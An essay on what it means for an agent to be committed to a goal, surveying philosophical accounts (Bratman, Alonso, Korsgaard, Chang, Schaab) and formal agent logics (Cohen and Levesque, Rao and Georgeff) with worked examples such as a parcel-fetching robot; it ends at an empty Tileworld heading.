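# What it means for an agent to be committed to a goal across changing environments and substrates

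## What is it to be committed to a goal, beyond wanting it or intending it?

An agent committed to a goal is attached to an outcome in a way that tends to last when the agent faces sacrifices, obstacles or reasons against pursuing it. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. Philosophers of action study commitment because momentary wants do not explain how people carry out projects that take years. Moral philosophers often use the word to mean something closer to accepting a principle. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s, when they wanted machines that could stick to a plan without rethinking it at every step.

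Everyday speech runs commitment together with having a goal, wanting something and intending to do something. One example is enough to pull them apart.

### Ruth learns Portuguese

Ruth's mother-in-law speaks only Portuguese, and Ruth would like to be able to talk to her. This is a desire, and by itself it requires Ruth to do very little. She may also want her evenings free, and she can rationally want both while knowing she can't have both. She can even want things she plays no part in bringing about, such as her mother-in-law learning English.

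A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about or maintain. Ruth may daydream about being able to hold a conversation in Portuguese, but it becomes her goal only once she starts doing things to achieve it.

In August she decides to take a class on Tuesday evenings. She now has an intention, a settled plan to do something. She intends an action of her own, whereas her goal is the state that the action should produce. English usage closely matches this distinction. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, sampled newspaper and magazine sentences and found that what people "intend", "plan" or "decide" concerned themselves in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what people "want", "wish" or "hope".

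An agent can also pursue a goal without intending to reach it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and steering a missile at a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward. He knows the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both, but each shot is hard, so it is sensible to try for both. Intending to hit both would be irrational, because he knows that is impossible. Nor does he intend to hit just one, since his attitude to the two targets is the same. He therefore aims at each target without intending to hit either.

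Commitment shows when something gets in the way of a goal. Suppose Ruth's employer offers her double pay to work on Tuesday evenings, when she has her Portuguese class. She needs the money and counts it as a real reason to stop, but she keeps going to the class. According to Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, this persistence makes commitment sturdier than mere intention. Suppose instead that the college cancels the class and Ruth finds a tutor. She no longer intends to attend on Tuesdays, but she is still attached to the goal of speaking Portuguese. Much of the philosophical writing, including Alonso's, concerns commitment to an *action*, such as going for a run this evening, but commitment to a goal allows the actions to change, sometimes completely.

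### Bratman's planning theory of intention

A long-standing approach in philosophy explained intention in terms of desire and belief, without a separate state of being settled on a plan. On this view, someone who raises an arm intending to hail a cab does so because they want a cab and believe that raising the arm will bring one. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) started instead with intentions about the future. He asked what people use them for, and why people don't just decide everything when the time comes.

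His first answer is that deliberation takes time, and people may have little time when they need to act, so it helps to decide beforehand and keep to the decision. His second is that people have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Ruth's husband, for example, can agree to put the children to bed on Tuesdays only if he can count on her being out then.

Intentions can be useful in this way only if they work differently from desires. Once Ruth has decided whether to take the class, the question is closed for her, whereas a desire to take it would leave the question open. Bratman (1990, reproduced in Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues' 2017 teaching slides on planning) describes his desire to play basketball that afternoon as "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do, since it still has to compete with his other desires.

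Someone who has settled a question also tends not to reopen it. Ruth does not ask herself each week whether learning Portuguese is a good idea. People can differ greatly in how readily they reconsider. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) quotes a passage from the 1987 book in which one planner reconsiders when things turn out slightly differently from what he expected, and another only after something like an earthquake.

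A decision raises further questions about how to carry it out. Ruth has to find the money for the fee and work out how to get to the college after work. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which summarises and extends the theory, Bratman stresses that people adopt plans in outline and fill them in as they go. Their existing plans narrow the options they consider. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He then compares a cab with a bus on speed, convenience and cost. Existing plans can rule out options in this way because a rational agent's intentions, unlike her desires, must be jointly achievable given what she believes.

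Finally, intentions control conduct. When Tuesday evening comes and nothing interferes, Ruth goes to the class or at least tries to. A desire can fail to lead to action without being defective. Alonso describes someone who wants to see a Scorsese film tonight and knows where it is showing, but stays in because he has decided to read a novel.

This counts as commitment partly because Ruth is now disposed to reason and act in ways that favour the class. Bratman gives a stronger reason in his discussion of changed circumstances. Suppose that someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered from scratch, she would reasonably choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements she has built around the play, and the gain from switching may be too small to justify it. In that case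 it is reasonable for her to see the play. Her earlier decision has affected what it is reasonable for her to do now, and this result is central to Bratman's claim that an intention commits the agent.

One worry is that an agent would have to do much of the reconsidering to find out whether it was worth doing. Bratman replies that people mostly do not calculate this, and rely on habits that lead them to notice some changes and not others. He assesses the habits first, by their expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires. If a habit does well enough by that test, leaving a plan alone out of that habit is reasonable, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have led to a better result. But someone who comes to believe that she *cannot* do what she intends must reconsider.

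*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older idea that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, against the view that it is a separate state of mind. The dispute matters less for commitment than one might expect. Both sides need to explain why people settle things and then act accordingly, and they disagree about what in the mind produces this behavior.

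A bigger difficulty is that every intention involves commitment in Bratman's sense, even the intention to have a glass of wine with dinner. Ordinary speakers do seem to recognise this minimal kind of commitment, which Malle and Knobe describe as having made up one's mind. They asked students to supply the missing verb in sentences about a woman and a move to Europe. When the sentence added that she had already given notice, 84% chose "plan", "intend" or "decide" over "want", "hope" or "need". When it said only that she would move next year, 41% did, and when it said "some day" and mentioned a childhood dream, 15% did. The sentences differ in more than how settled the woman is, since mentioning a childhood dream itself suggests the verb "hope", so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much being settled matters. The study also concerns how people classify the minds of others, which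 may not match what goes on in those minds. Still, being settled is evidently part of the everyday idea of intending, though it falls well short of what people mean when they call someone committed to a cause or to a child.

### Promises, precommitment and logic

"Commitment" has other uses that are easy to mistake for this one.

Ruth might promise her mother-in-law that they will talk in Portuguese by the summer. The promise gives her mother-in-law a claim on her that stands even if Ruth stops caring about the language in January. But people also make promises they never mean to keep, and pursue goals for decades without owing them to anyone. Malle and Knobe say explicitly that commitment in their sense requires no promise to others or to oneself. Alonso also sets aside theories that treat commitment as a normative relation, one that binds a person whatever her state of mind.

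Precommitment means restricting one's own later options to keep to a course of action. In September Ruth could ask her employer to take her name off the Tuesday overtime list for the year. When the double pay is offered in November, she cannot take it, and she goes to class. We can no longer tell from her attendance whether she would have gone anyway, because the restriction would have had much the same effect on someone whose interest had faded.

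According to Malle and Knobe, observers infer commitment when someone invests early, gives up alternatives, or exposes herself to criticism by announcing a plan in public. These actions can be signs of attachment to a goal, but a person can also take them because she does not trust her attachment to last.

The logical sense of commitment is further from commitment to a goal. Someone who says that every evening class at the college is full has committed herself to the claim that the evening Portuguese class there is full. This commitment follows from what she said, even if she has never thought about the Portuguese class, wants nothing from it, and isn't disposed to do anything about it.

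### Changing the environment and changing the substrate

An agent's environment is everything outside it that affects what its actions bring about. When the college cancels the class, Ruth's environment changes even if she doesn't, because turning up on Tuesday at seven no longer helps her learn Portuguese. Makowski objects that Bratman's theory gives the planner's surroundings only a vestigial role, and proposes a further norm, that people should keep their plans flexible and fit them to what the environment demands. That seems right for plans, but it leaves open how much a plan can change before the planner is no longer pursuing the same goal.

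An agent's substrate is the physical or computational system that holds its states and runs its processes. Ruth's substrate is her brain and the rest of her body. Nobody knows how to move her to a different one, but a technician can change a warehouse robot's substrate by copying its control program, stored plans and memory onto a new computer with a different processor. The robot's warehouse and job stay the same.

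When an agent's environment changes, we can ask whether it is still committed to its goal. A change of substrate raises the same question, but it may also be unclear whether the agent is still the same one.

### Four cases that are hard to fit together

Alonso describes a student set on law school who turns down a holiday to prepare for the entrance exam because she wants to defend vulnerable people. A parent finds that he cannot abandon his child, although he never decided to become so attached. An animal mother dies for her brood, though nothing suggests that she has weighed the reasons for doing so. A planning robot keeps working towards a delivery until its rules allow it to stop. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) similarly specifies an artificial agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal.

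A definition based on the student will probably say that she has reasons she thinks are good, and that they keep her on course when the invitation arrives. This would exclude the animal, since there is little reason to think she has a view about which reasons are good. Bratman's theory does not obviously include her either, because it concerns agents who settle questions and plan in stages. It suits the robot better. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used it to design a reasoning system for artificial agents with limited resources, in which existing plans restrict how much further reasoning the agent must do. The theory is also hard to apply to the parent, because he probably never saw standing by his child as an open question.

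Commitment seems to require more than behaviour that keeps returning to the same end when something disturbs it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on every time an open window cools the room, but hardly anybody would call it committed to 20 degrees. An account that starts from the animal instead of the student therefore has to say what the animal has and the thermostat lacks, without naming something that only the student has.

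## What keeps a commitment in place when reasons against it appear?

The student who turned down a holiday to prepare for law school could say that she kept to her plan because she thinks defending vulnerable people matters more than a summer away. Alonso builds his account of commitment around answers like hers. On his "hybrid view", being committed to doing something means intending to do it and endorsing reasons for it that the agent regards as strong enough to outweigh at least some of the reasons against. Other philosophers doubt that such reasons are what keep a person committed, and some think she has some of her reasons only because she committed herself.

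### Alonso's hybrid view

To find out what endorsement contributes, Alonso first looks for an intention that lacks it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people sometimes act intentionally for no particular reason. A woman in a coffee shop starts to doodle. She intends to doodle, because she goes back to her drawing if somebody interrupts to ask the time. But when a neighbour she likes walks in, she stops to talk to him, and she would have stopped just as readily if she had remembered an errand.

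Suppose she can't stand the neighbour who walks in. She thinks he won't notice her if she stays bent over the page, so she now has a reason to go on doodling. When her husband suggests leaving to run an errand, she asks him to wait a little. If he had suggested it while she was doodling idly, she would have put the pen down at once. She has the same intention as before, but she now bases it on a reason she thinks outweighs his request.

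Alonso uses the case of the idle doodler to distinguish two kinds of stability. An intention is stable *within a context* if it lasts as long as the agent acquires no relevant new reasons to do something else. He thinks every intention has this kind of stability, but the doodler shows how weak it is. An intention is stable *across contexts*, or counterfactually robust, if it would also last in various situations where the agent did acquire such reasons. The wider the range of situations in which the agent would keep the intention, including ones that never come about, the more robust it is. In his view, intentions get this robustness from the reasons that agents endorse and respond to.

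Alonso thinks commitment comes in degrees, because he sees no way to fix in advance how strong a reason must seem to an agent before it counts. The stronger she takes her reasons to be, the more committed she is. He partly agrees that it sounds odd to call the woman hiding from her neighbour *committed* to doodling, since in typical cases the reasons come from something the agent deeply values.

Alonso illustrates this with two students who plan to go to law school. Claire, who stays to study despite an invitation, dreams of becoming a public defender. Harold comes from a long line of attorneys and thinks it would be nice to carry on the tradition. Both major in philosophy, have taken pre-law classes, and believe the coming summer is their last chance to prepare for the entrance exam. But when Harold receives an invitation like Claire's, he accepts it, sees that his new priorities don't fit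 with law school, and drops the plan. They had behaved much the same until then, but Alonso thinks Claire was more committed all along.

The same goes for smaller undertakings. Alonso imagines someone who decides in the morning to run five miles that evening, but after a stressful day would rather go to a bar. If she planned the run for her health, she may well judge that an evening out matters more. If someone has offered her a lot of money to run, or she has promised to join a friend, she will probably run. He counts her as more committed in the last two cases because she sees her reasons for running as stronger.

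Alonso also thinks that people need commitments to make plans with one another. Bratman argued that intentions let people do this. But suppose you know that a friend intends to visit a Picasso exhibition on Saturday for no reason at all. You would be unwise to arrange to meet him there, because he may drop the idea as soon as he thinks about it. You need to know that he has reasons for going that will still hold if he gets a better offer. A defender of Bratman could accept most of this, since the intentions that philosophers discuss are nearly always ones that people have reasons for. Alonso agrees that they are, and concludes that philosophers have credited intention alone with stability that comes partly from those reasons.

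The hybrid view is less able to explain how a commitment could hold when the reasons against it seem at least as strong as the reasons for it. Claire turns down the holiday because she judges that law school matters more. Someone with the same values who had made no commitment, and who weighed her options afresh every morning, would turn it down too. When Alonso's agent judges that the reasons against her plan are stronger, as the health-conscious runner does, she gives it up. Her endorsement therefore helps her resist only reasons she already judges to be weaker. Her intention makes her reluctant to reopen the question, but Alonso argues that this reluctance is slight. Many people expect a commitment to count for something even on a day when the holiday looks at least as good as law school.

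### Korsgaard and Wallace on willing an end

Alonso takes the idea that commitment requires endorsement from Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher who goes further and holds that commitment consists entirely of endorsement. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asks why people ought to take the means to their ends, and traces the requirement to their own autonomy. On her view, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and this means giving oneself a law, which is a general principle about which features of one's circumstances give one reason to act.

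Korsgaard writes that if I am to stay committed to an end when I am tired or tempted, I "must have something to say to myself about why I am doing that". I can't say only that I wanted the end yesterday, because today I want something else. I need to see myself as having a reason to pursue it.

R. Jay Wallace (2001) sees no reason why people should be psychologically unable to carry out an intention that they can't justify. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, he imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books, though he doesn't believe that this is good in any way. As he carries the books to the fire, he can tell himself that he resolved to burn them, but he admits that this doesn't justify doing it.

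Wallace adds that Korsgaard's view leaves no room for akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. If choosing something were the same as endorsing it, nobody could choose what she thought was the worse option, yet people often seem to do so. Someone may think that he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum, drive out to get one anyway, and keep looking after finding one shop closed and another out of stock. Wallace also describes a "volitional inertia" that keeps people doing things they no longer think worthwhile, such as flipping through television channels long after they have found nothing worth watching.

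Korsgaard also argues from what makes an action the agent's own. The agent must be able to fail to follow through on a choice, or we couldn't tell the choice apart from a force that merely pushes her along. She thinks that only a general normative principle provides a standard for such failures. Wallace accepts that failure must be possible, but points out that a plan is enough to provide the standard. The book-burner fails to carry out his plan if he forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, whether or not he approves of burning books.

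Alonso partly agrees with each of them. Like Wallace, he thinks that a person can intend something without endorsing it. He also thinks, following Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton, that she can endorse a reason without intending to act on it, so endorsement can't be all there is to commitment. But he denies that "I resolved to" answers Korsgaard's question of what justifies carrying on, because a person can resolve to do something for no reason just as easily as she can want it for no reason. He therefore keeps endorsement as a necessary part of commitment.

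This reply is weaker than it looks, because Wallace had already granted that the resolution is not a justification. His point was that people carry on without a justification, and Alonso doesn't show that they can't. A better case for endorsement comes from what Wallace concedes elsewhere. If you intend to do something next Saturday that you think you shouldn't do, you will hope not to go through with it, and you can hardly make other plans around it. Large obstacles or boredom will probably make you give up. Once the book-burner's initial anger has faded and a football game on television catches his interest, he will almost certainly stop.

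People who persist without endorsing what they do tend to persist briefly, while a mood lasts. This is a good reason to expect endorsement behind commitments that last for years, but it doesn't show that endorsement is part of what commitment is. A man might pursue a grudge for forty years while thinking it worthless, and Alonso and a follower of Wallace would disagree about whether to call him committed.

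### Resolutions, and whether they are worth keeping

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) deals more directly with times when giving up looks attractive. A resolution, in Holton's sense, is an intention that a person forms to withstand temptations she expects to face later. Someone who resolves in the morning not to drink at a party doesn't want the decision to depend on how things seem to her at ten in the evening. The hybrid view had trouble explaining this kind of resistance to temptation.

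In *The Logic of Commitment* (2018), the political philosopher Gary Chartier defines a commitment as a plan or resolution that the agent treats as "not to be simply altered at will". Kurt Sylvan notes in his review how close this is to Holton's view. Chartier also lists ways to make a plan hold. People can penalise themselves for breaking it, or train themselves to become people who keep commitments. When tempted, they can look back to their past commitments for motivation or, following an idea from Robert Nozick, treat one lapse as if it were giving up altogether. Chartier thinks that keeping one commitment makes a person more likely to keep others. This may conflict with Holton's idea that resolutions drain the mental power they depend on, and Sylvan regrets that Chartier doesn't consult experimental work that might help to settle the question.

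Sylvan's main complaint is that these are reasons to have commitments in general and don't favour any particular commitment. The problem is most obvious in personal relationships. Imagine a man who stays with his wife because he would hate to be someone who breaks resolutions. He has held out against temptation, but she would be right to feel that he had missed the point. According to Sylvan, nobody can commit to another person without seeing that person's interests as reasons to act in certain ways.

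Chartier thinks that sticking to one's choices gives a life an inner consistency, which he counts as part of well-being. But according to Ruth Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Cheshire Calhoun's *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009) argues that a well-lived life doesn't require commitments. Chang takes this claim to be about promises and agreements, and is inclined to accept it if so. She suspects that the commitments people make privately matter more to a good life, but she doesn't argue for this. Calhoun probably didn't mean only promises, because Alonso cites the same article for a case like one of his own, about someone who pursues a career plan without being committed to it.

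According to Alonso's summary, Calhoun also observes that whether an intention lasts depends partly on what happens after the person forms it and whether she notices and responds. If Harold had never received an invitation, he might have gone to law school and practised for thirty years. People looking back on his career would probably have called him committed, but on Alonso's view they would have overestimated his commitment.

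### Chang's account of reasons created by the will

Chang tries to explain how committing yourself could give you a reason to stay. Suppose Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. If he is the barista you chat with every morning, you may have a reason to tip him generously, but no special reason to buy his ticket. If you are committed to him as a partner, you may well have a reason to buy it, and may even have a reason to give him a kidney. Chang thinks your commitment explains the difference, so an account of commitment must show how it could do so. She has in mind "internal" commitments, which, unlike promises, don't need anyone else's acceptance. You could make one to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room.

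Chang considers the familiar states of mind in turn and rejects each as an account of commitment. Being committed to Harry is not *believing* that your relationship with him has special value, she argues, because the belief doesn't give you a reason to give up a kidney. If the belief is false, it can hardly explain why you have that reason. If it is true, the value of the relationship explains the reason, and would do so even if you had never noticed it. Chang also imagines a double of yours with an identical Harry and identical evidence. It could be reasonable for you to commit and for your double not to, whereas if the evidence about the relationship's value is uncertain, both of you should suspend belief.

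Chang requires that a commitment be something a person could decide on. Desires and dispositions fail this requirement, since nobody comes to want something merely by deciding to want it. A commitment can also go against desire. In her example, an unhappy wife has no wish to be with her husband but may still be committed to him.

An intention can't supply the missing reason either. Intending to cut off your thumb at noon doesn't give you any reason to do it. Chang comes closest to accepting a suggestion drawn from Bratman, that being committed to Harry is having a policy of *treating* his interests as reasons. But if his interests aren't reasons for you, the policy is a kind of pretence, and if they already are, the policy can't be what makes them reasons.

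She also rejects endorsement, but she discusses only the endorsement of one's own desires, such as willing that your desire to help Harry should move you to act. She thinks this makes commitment too inward-looking, because it would fit a narcissist who wants her own concerns to be effective and happens to be concerned about Harry. This criticism doesn't apply to Alonso's example, in which Claire endorses something outside herself, the importance of protecting vulnerable people's rights.

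Chang concludes that a commitment is at bottom an act of will. You will that Harry's interests be reasons for you, and in the right conditions this makes them reasons. Suppose Harry is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before you committed to him, you would have thought of emptying it as the nurses' job, but now you may see a reason to do it yourself. Chang compares this act of will to stipulating what a word means. If you decide to use "glig" for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful, that is what you mean by it from then on.

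Chang calls reasons that don't come from the will, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, "given" reasons. People can create reasons of their own only when the given reasons leave it open which option is better supported, without making the options equal, or when they favour one option by an indeterminate amount. Even then, if the given reasons favour one option, a created reason never makes another option better supported. A cancer researcher close to a breakthrough may have most reason to keep both kidneys, because the anaesthetic would dull the creativity she needs. Committing to Harry weakens the case for keeping them, but she should still keep them. For the same reason, a mafioso can't give himself most reason to shoot off a rival's kneecaps just by willing it.

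This repairs part of the hybrid view, because Claire's commitment now counts in its own right. Suppose that the given reasons don't settle whether she should study or travel. If she has committed herself to law school, the reason she created by doing so can tip the balance towards studying. A classmate who had made no such commitment would not have that reason. Claire's commitment counts for less if the holiday becomes clearly the better choice, since a created reason can then only reduce the difference.

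The reason a person creates by committing herself also lasts only as long as she goes on willing it, a problem Chang raises herself. If a couple grow apart, one of them may steel her will and carry on, or she may stop willing her partner's interests to be reasons, which ends the commitment. Chang replies that leaving can still have serious consequences, because her partner has come to rely on her and she may owe him amends. A fan who commits herself to a prince who will never hear of her can leave with few consequences, and Chang thinks that is as it should be.

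But much of what counts against leaving Harry comes from his expectations, so it does little to explain what keeps someone at a private project that nobody else is counting on. Chang even says that the unhappy wife might make a policy of disregarding her husband's interests and still be committed to him, provided that she wills those interests to be reasons. A commitment like that might never lead her to do anything for him. Chang offers an explanation of why committed people have special reasons, but having a reason doesn't guarantee that a person will keep to her commitment.

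### Schaab on answering to oneself

In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Janis Schaab (2019) argues that Chang can't even explain how commitments bind. Schaab starts from the idea that a genuine reason must be one that a person can fail to act on. Suppose someone has committed himself to a career in philosophy and then chooses to stop pursuing it. On Chang's view, he had a special reason to pursue it only because he willed it. By choosing to stop, he seems to have withdrawn his will, so the reason is gone and he can't be at fault for ignoring it. If other people had come to rely on him, he could be at fault for letting them down, but not simply for failing to do what he had committed himself to do.

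Chang can say more in reply than Schaab allows. On her account, one test of whether you are still committed to Harry in some respect is how his needs strike you. If the full bedpan still seems to be your responsibility, and you leave it because you are tired, you have failed to act on a reason without withdrawing it. Schaab anticipates something like this reply and answers that Chang does not explain how deciding not to act differs from ceasing to will the reason. Chang may owe that explanation, but people decide against things they still see good reason to do, as Wallace's cases of akrasia suggest, and it would be surprising if willed reasons were an exception.

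Schaab's own proposal draws on the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, he has a reason to move because he is making her worse off. He has a further reason because Bella has the authority to demand that he move, though she can also release him from that demand. Schaab thinks that a person who commits herself makes a similar demand on herself. She then owes it to herself to meet that demand and is accountable to herself for doing so. On this view, she can end the commitment by releasing herself from the demand, which is different from breaking it by ignoring the demand.

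The proposal fits how people talk and feel about their failures. They often reproach themselves for neglecting a commitment, sometimes even when they had good reason to put something else first. They don't feel this way about ordinary reasons. People pass over good reasons to do other things all day, and it would be absurd to feel guilty about each one.

Unlike Arnold, a self-committed person can release herself. At the end of her stressful day, the runner is in the position of both Arnold and Bella, so she can waive the demand and go to the bar. A conscientious person may find that hard, but then her conscientiousness holds her to the run. Being accountable to herself isn't enough alone to stop her from releasing herself whenever the run becomes unattractive.

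Schaab also puts a moral limit on commitment, which makes his account a poor guide to people's attachment to their goals. He thinks a demand on oneself must be justifiable to everybody, so a person who tries to commit himself to enslaving someone gives himself no reason to do it. Chang accepts that people can commit themselves to serial murder. Her account is surely the better description of people, because a slave trader can stick to his trade through shipwreck and bankruptcy. When Schaab denies that such a man has bound himself, he is talking about the commitment's authority, which leaves open how firmly the man holds to it.

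Sylvan suggests that the value of a thing could justify staying with it. No one can respond properly to more than a small fraction of the valuable things in the world, though full commitment to any of them would be fitting, so people have to be partial. If Claire has given herself to the law, its value is enough to justify continuing with it and passing over other things that might be just as good. This would explain why an attractive alternative needn't unsettle her, since she never had to believe that nothing else was as good. But the law has the same value for a medical student, and medicine has the same value for Claire. To explain why each of them should continue, Sylvan would have to mention what each has already chosen, so having made a commitment seems to matter after all.

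### Is robustness what commitment is, or only a sign of it?

Since all these explanations are open to dispute, one could define commitment by its robustness and leave the cause open. An agent would then be committed to the extent that she would keep her goal across a wide range of possible circumstances. This definition gets Claire and Harold right, even for the years before they received any invitations. It could also cover an animal that has no views about reasons. Alonso doesn't define commitment this way. He holds that an intention becomes robust when the agent endorses reasons for it, so robustness is good evidence of commitment but not the whole of it.

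Persistence can't be all there is to commitment if habit alone can make people persist. A man who has eaten lunch at the same café for thirty years might keep going despite price rises, a change of cook and his doctor's advice, without caring where he ate. A committed person can also persist less than one would expect. Someone devoted to an elderly friend may stop visiting him while she is severely depressed, and it would be harsh to conclude that she was never committed to him.

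But robustness is more than a symptom of commitment. Suppose a husband looks after his wife well for forty years, but would have left within a week if she had lost her money. She never loses it, so he never leaves. Most people would deny that he loved her or was committed to her, and their only grounds would be how he would have acted in a situation that never arose. An attachment that would have ended so easily, over something so irrelevant to her, isn't a commitment to *her*, whatever he felt at the time.

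The husband also shows that counting the situations in which someone would persist isn't enough. He might have stayed through illness, disgrace and more attractive rivals, as long as the money lasted. The same difficulty arises with Alonso's paid runner. He counts her as more committed to the run than the person who runs for her health, because the money outweighs the attraction of the bar. He is thinking of new reasons *against* the run. If the sponsor withdrew the money, she would have no reason left to go, while the health-conscious runner would be unaffected. Which runner is more committed therefore depends on whether we imagine adding a reason against running or removing the reason for it.

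A runner paid by a sponsor may be committed to running or to the pay. If she would stay at home once the money was gone, and would swim instead if the sponsor preferred to pay for swimming, she was never especially attached to running, though she may be thoroughly committed to earning the money. What she would keep doing and what she would drop are better evidence of her goal than the five miles she runs this evening.

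## When should a committed agent give up its goal?

You can learn a lot about what the sponsored runner is committed to by asking what would make her stop. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by what would make an agent give up its goal. The definition doesn't mention endorsement or an act of will, so a programmer can apply it to a machine without first deciding whether machines are capable of either.

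### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

In symbols, an agent x has a *persistent goal* that p when:

```
(P-GOAL x p)  ≡  (GOAL x (LATER p))
               ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
               ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                         ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
```

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) set out this formula in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, but they write CHOOSE where Cohen and Levesque write GOAL.

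The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, each a complete history with a past and a future. The agent believes (BEL) whatever is true in all of these worlds. From this set it chooses the worlds it wants to be in, and its goals (GOAL) are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds.

Suppose p means that Ruth can hold a conversation in Portuguese. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some time, so the first line requires that in every future she has chosen, she learns to do this. The second line requires her to believe that she can't do it yet. In the last two lines, ∨ means "or" and □ means "always", so □¬p means that she will never be able to. BEFORE means that if Ruth ever gives up the goal, she must first have come to believe either that she can already converse in Portuguese or that she never will be able to.

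Under this definition, Ruth can't give up her goal for any other reason. She would keep it if her employer doubled her pay, and even if her mother-in-law became fluent in English. Cohen and Levesque call such an agent "fanatical".

Either of the two beliefs permits her to stop and also forces her to, because she can choose only among worlds that fit her beliefs. Once she is sure that she will never learn, she doesn't learn in any of the worlds she can choose.

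Cohen and Levesque also define a relativised version, which adds a further condition for dropping the goal. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention, illustrates it with a student who returns to his dormitory late without a key. He plans to climb over the wall, but then another student arrives and opens the door. A fanatic would still climb the wall, because he hasn't climbed it yet and still could. If the student's goal is relative to needing a way in, he can drop the goal and use the door.

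In Meyer and colleagues' formula, the further condition only has to become true, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), the agent has to believe the condition is true. Belief seems the better choice, because a student halfway up the back wall can't respond to the door opening if he hasn't seen it open.

The relativised version suits the sponsored runner, who has a persistent goal of running five miles relative to being paid for it. The other runner has the same goal relative to its being good for her health. The condition in each goal identifies the further goal that the running serves.

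### Rao and Georgeff's three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, and locate commitment in the rules by which an agent revises its intentions. In their logic a possible world is a tree, whose branches are the different ways things could go from here. Something is *inevitable* if it is true on every branch, and *optional* if it is true on at least one. The symbol ◇p means that p is true sooner or later. Their axiom for a "blindly" committed agent is:

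```
INTEND(inevitable ◇p)  ⊃  inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))
```

Here ⊃ means "if … then" and U means "until". If the agent intends that p come about, then on every branch it keeps this intention until it believes p. The axioms for the other two kinds of agent differ only in what follows "until".

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until… | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | it believes it has succeeded |
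| Single-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

An open-minded agent can also give up a goal it believes it cannot achieve, because Rao and Georgeff don't let an agent have such a goal.

They say that Cohen and Levesque's fanatic corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. The match isn't exact, because the fanatic can stop only when it is sure that p will never happen, while the single-minded agent can stop once it is no longer sure that p is possible.

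The word "inevitable" in the axioms also matters for people like Harold, who would have dropped law school if he had received an invitation. Cohen and Levesque's worlds don't branch, so their third clause concerns only what actually happens. If no invitation ever comes and Harold keeps his goal until he is a lawyer, he satisfies the definition and counts as a fanatic. Rao and Georgeff's axioms cover every branch, so if Harold gives up law school on a branch where an invitation arrives, he isn't single-minded, even if that branch never happens. Their version therefore comes closer to the counterfactual robustness that seemed essential to commitment in the case of the husband who would have left if his wife had lost her money.

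### A robot goes to fetch a parcel

Suppose an office sends a robot across town to collect a parcel from a depot. The robot intends for the parcel to end up at the office. On the way, it receives one of three messages.

| News | Blind robot | Single-minded robot | Open-minded robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire has destroyed the parcel | Keeps trying | Stops | Stops |
| The usual road is closed, but another is open | Takes the other road | Takes the other road | Takes the other road |
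| Nobody wants the parcel any more | Fetches it | Fetches it | Stops, if it has dropped the goal |

In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent that intends something must believe it possible. The robot therefore can't keep its intention and also accept that the parcel burned in the fire. Because its commitment is blind, it keeps the intention and has to go on believing that the parcel is there to collect. Another axiom requires every agent to eventually drop each of its intentions. Rao and Georgeff prove from this that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, which would be false after the fire.

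A robot can be committed to its route as well as its goal, since Rao and Georgeff's axioms can apply to means as well as ends. If the road is closed, a robot blindly committed to driving down it will wait at the barrier even when another road is open. A robot that is single-minded about the route will drop it if the road has closed for good, but may wait all night if the road reopens in the morning, because the route is still possible. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot could easily abandon the parcel for another errand, but wouldn't reconsider its route while that route remained possible.

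The open-minded robot doesn't necessarily stop when nobody wants the parcel. The axiom allows it to stop if its goals have changed, but includes no rule for when they should change. If its programmer gave it the goal of having the parcel at the office whether or not anyone wants it, the robot will carry on. With Cohen and Levesque's relativised version, the programmer can deal with this directly by making the goal depend on somebody wanting the parcel.

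None of the robots treats expense as a reason to give up its goal. If the toll on the only open road exceeds the parcel's value, the single-minded robot still pays it, because fetching the parcel is still possible. According to Meyer and colleagues, Sadek and Bretier proposed an even stronger definition, on which an agent is committed to doing everything it can to achieve its goal. Critics objected that someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris would then have to steal a car if a train strike left no other way to get there. A programmer can add a spending limit as another condition for dropping the goal, but these logics don't specify how to choose the limit.

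### The Tileworld experiments

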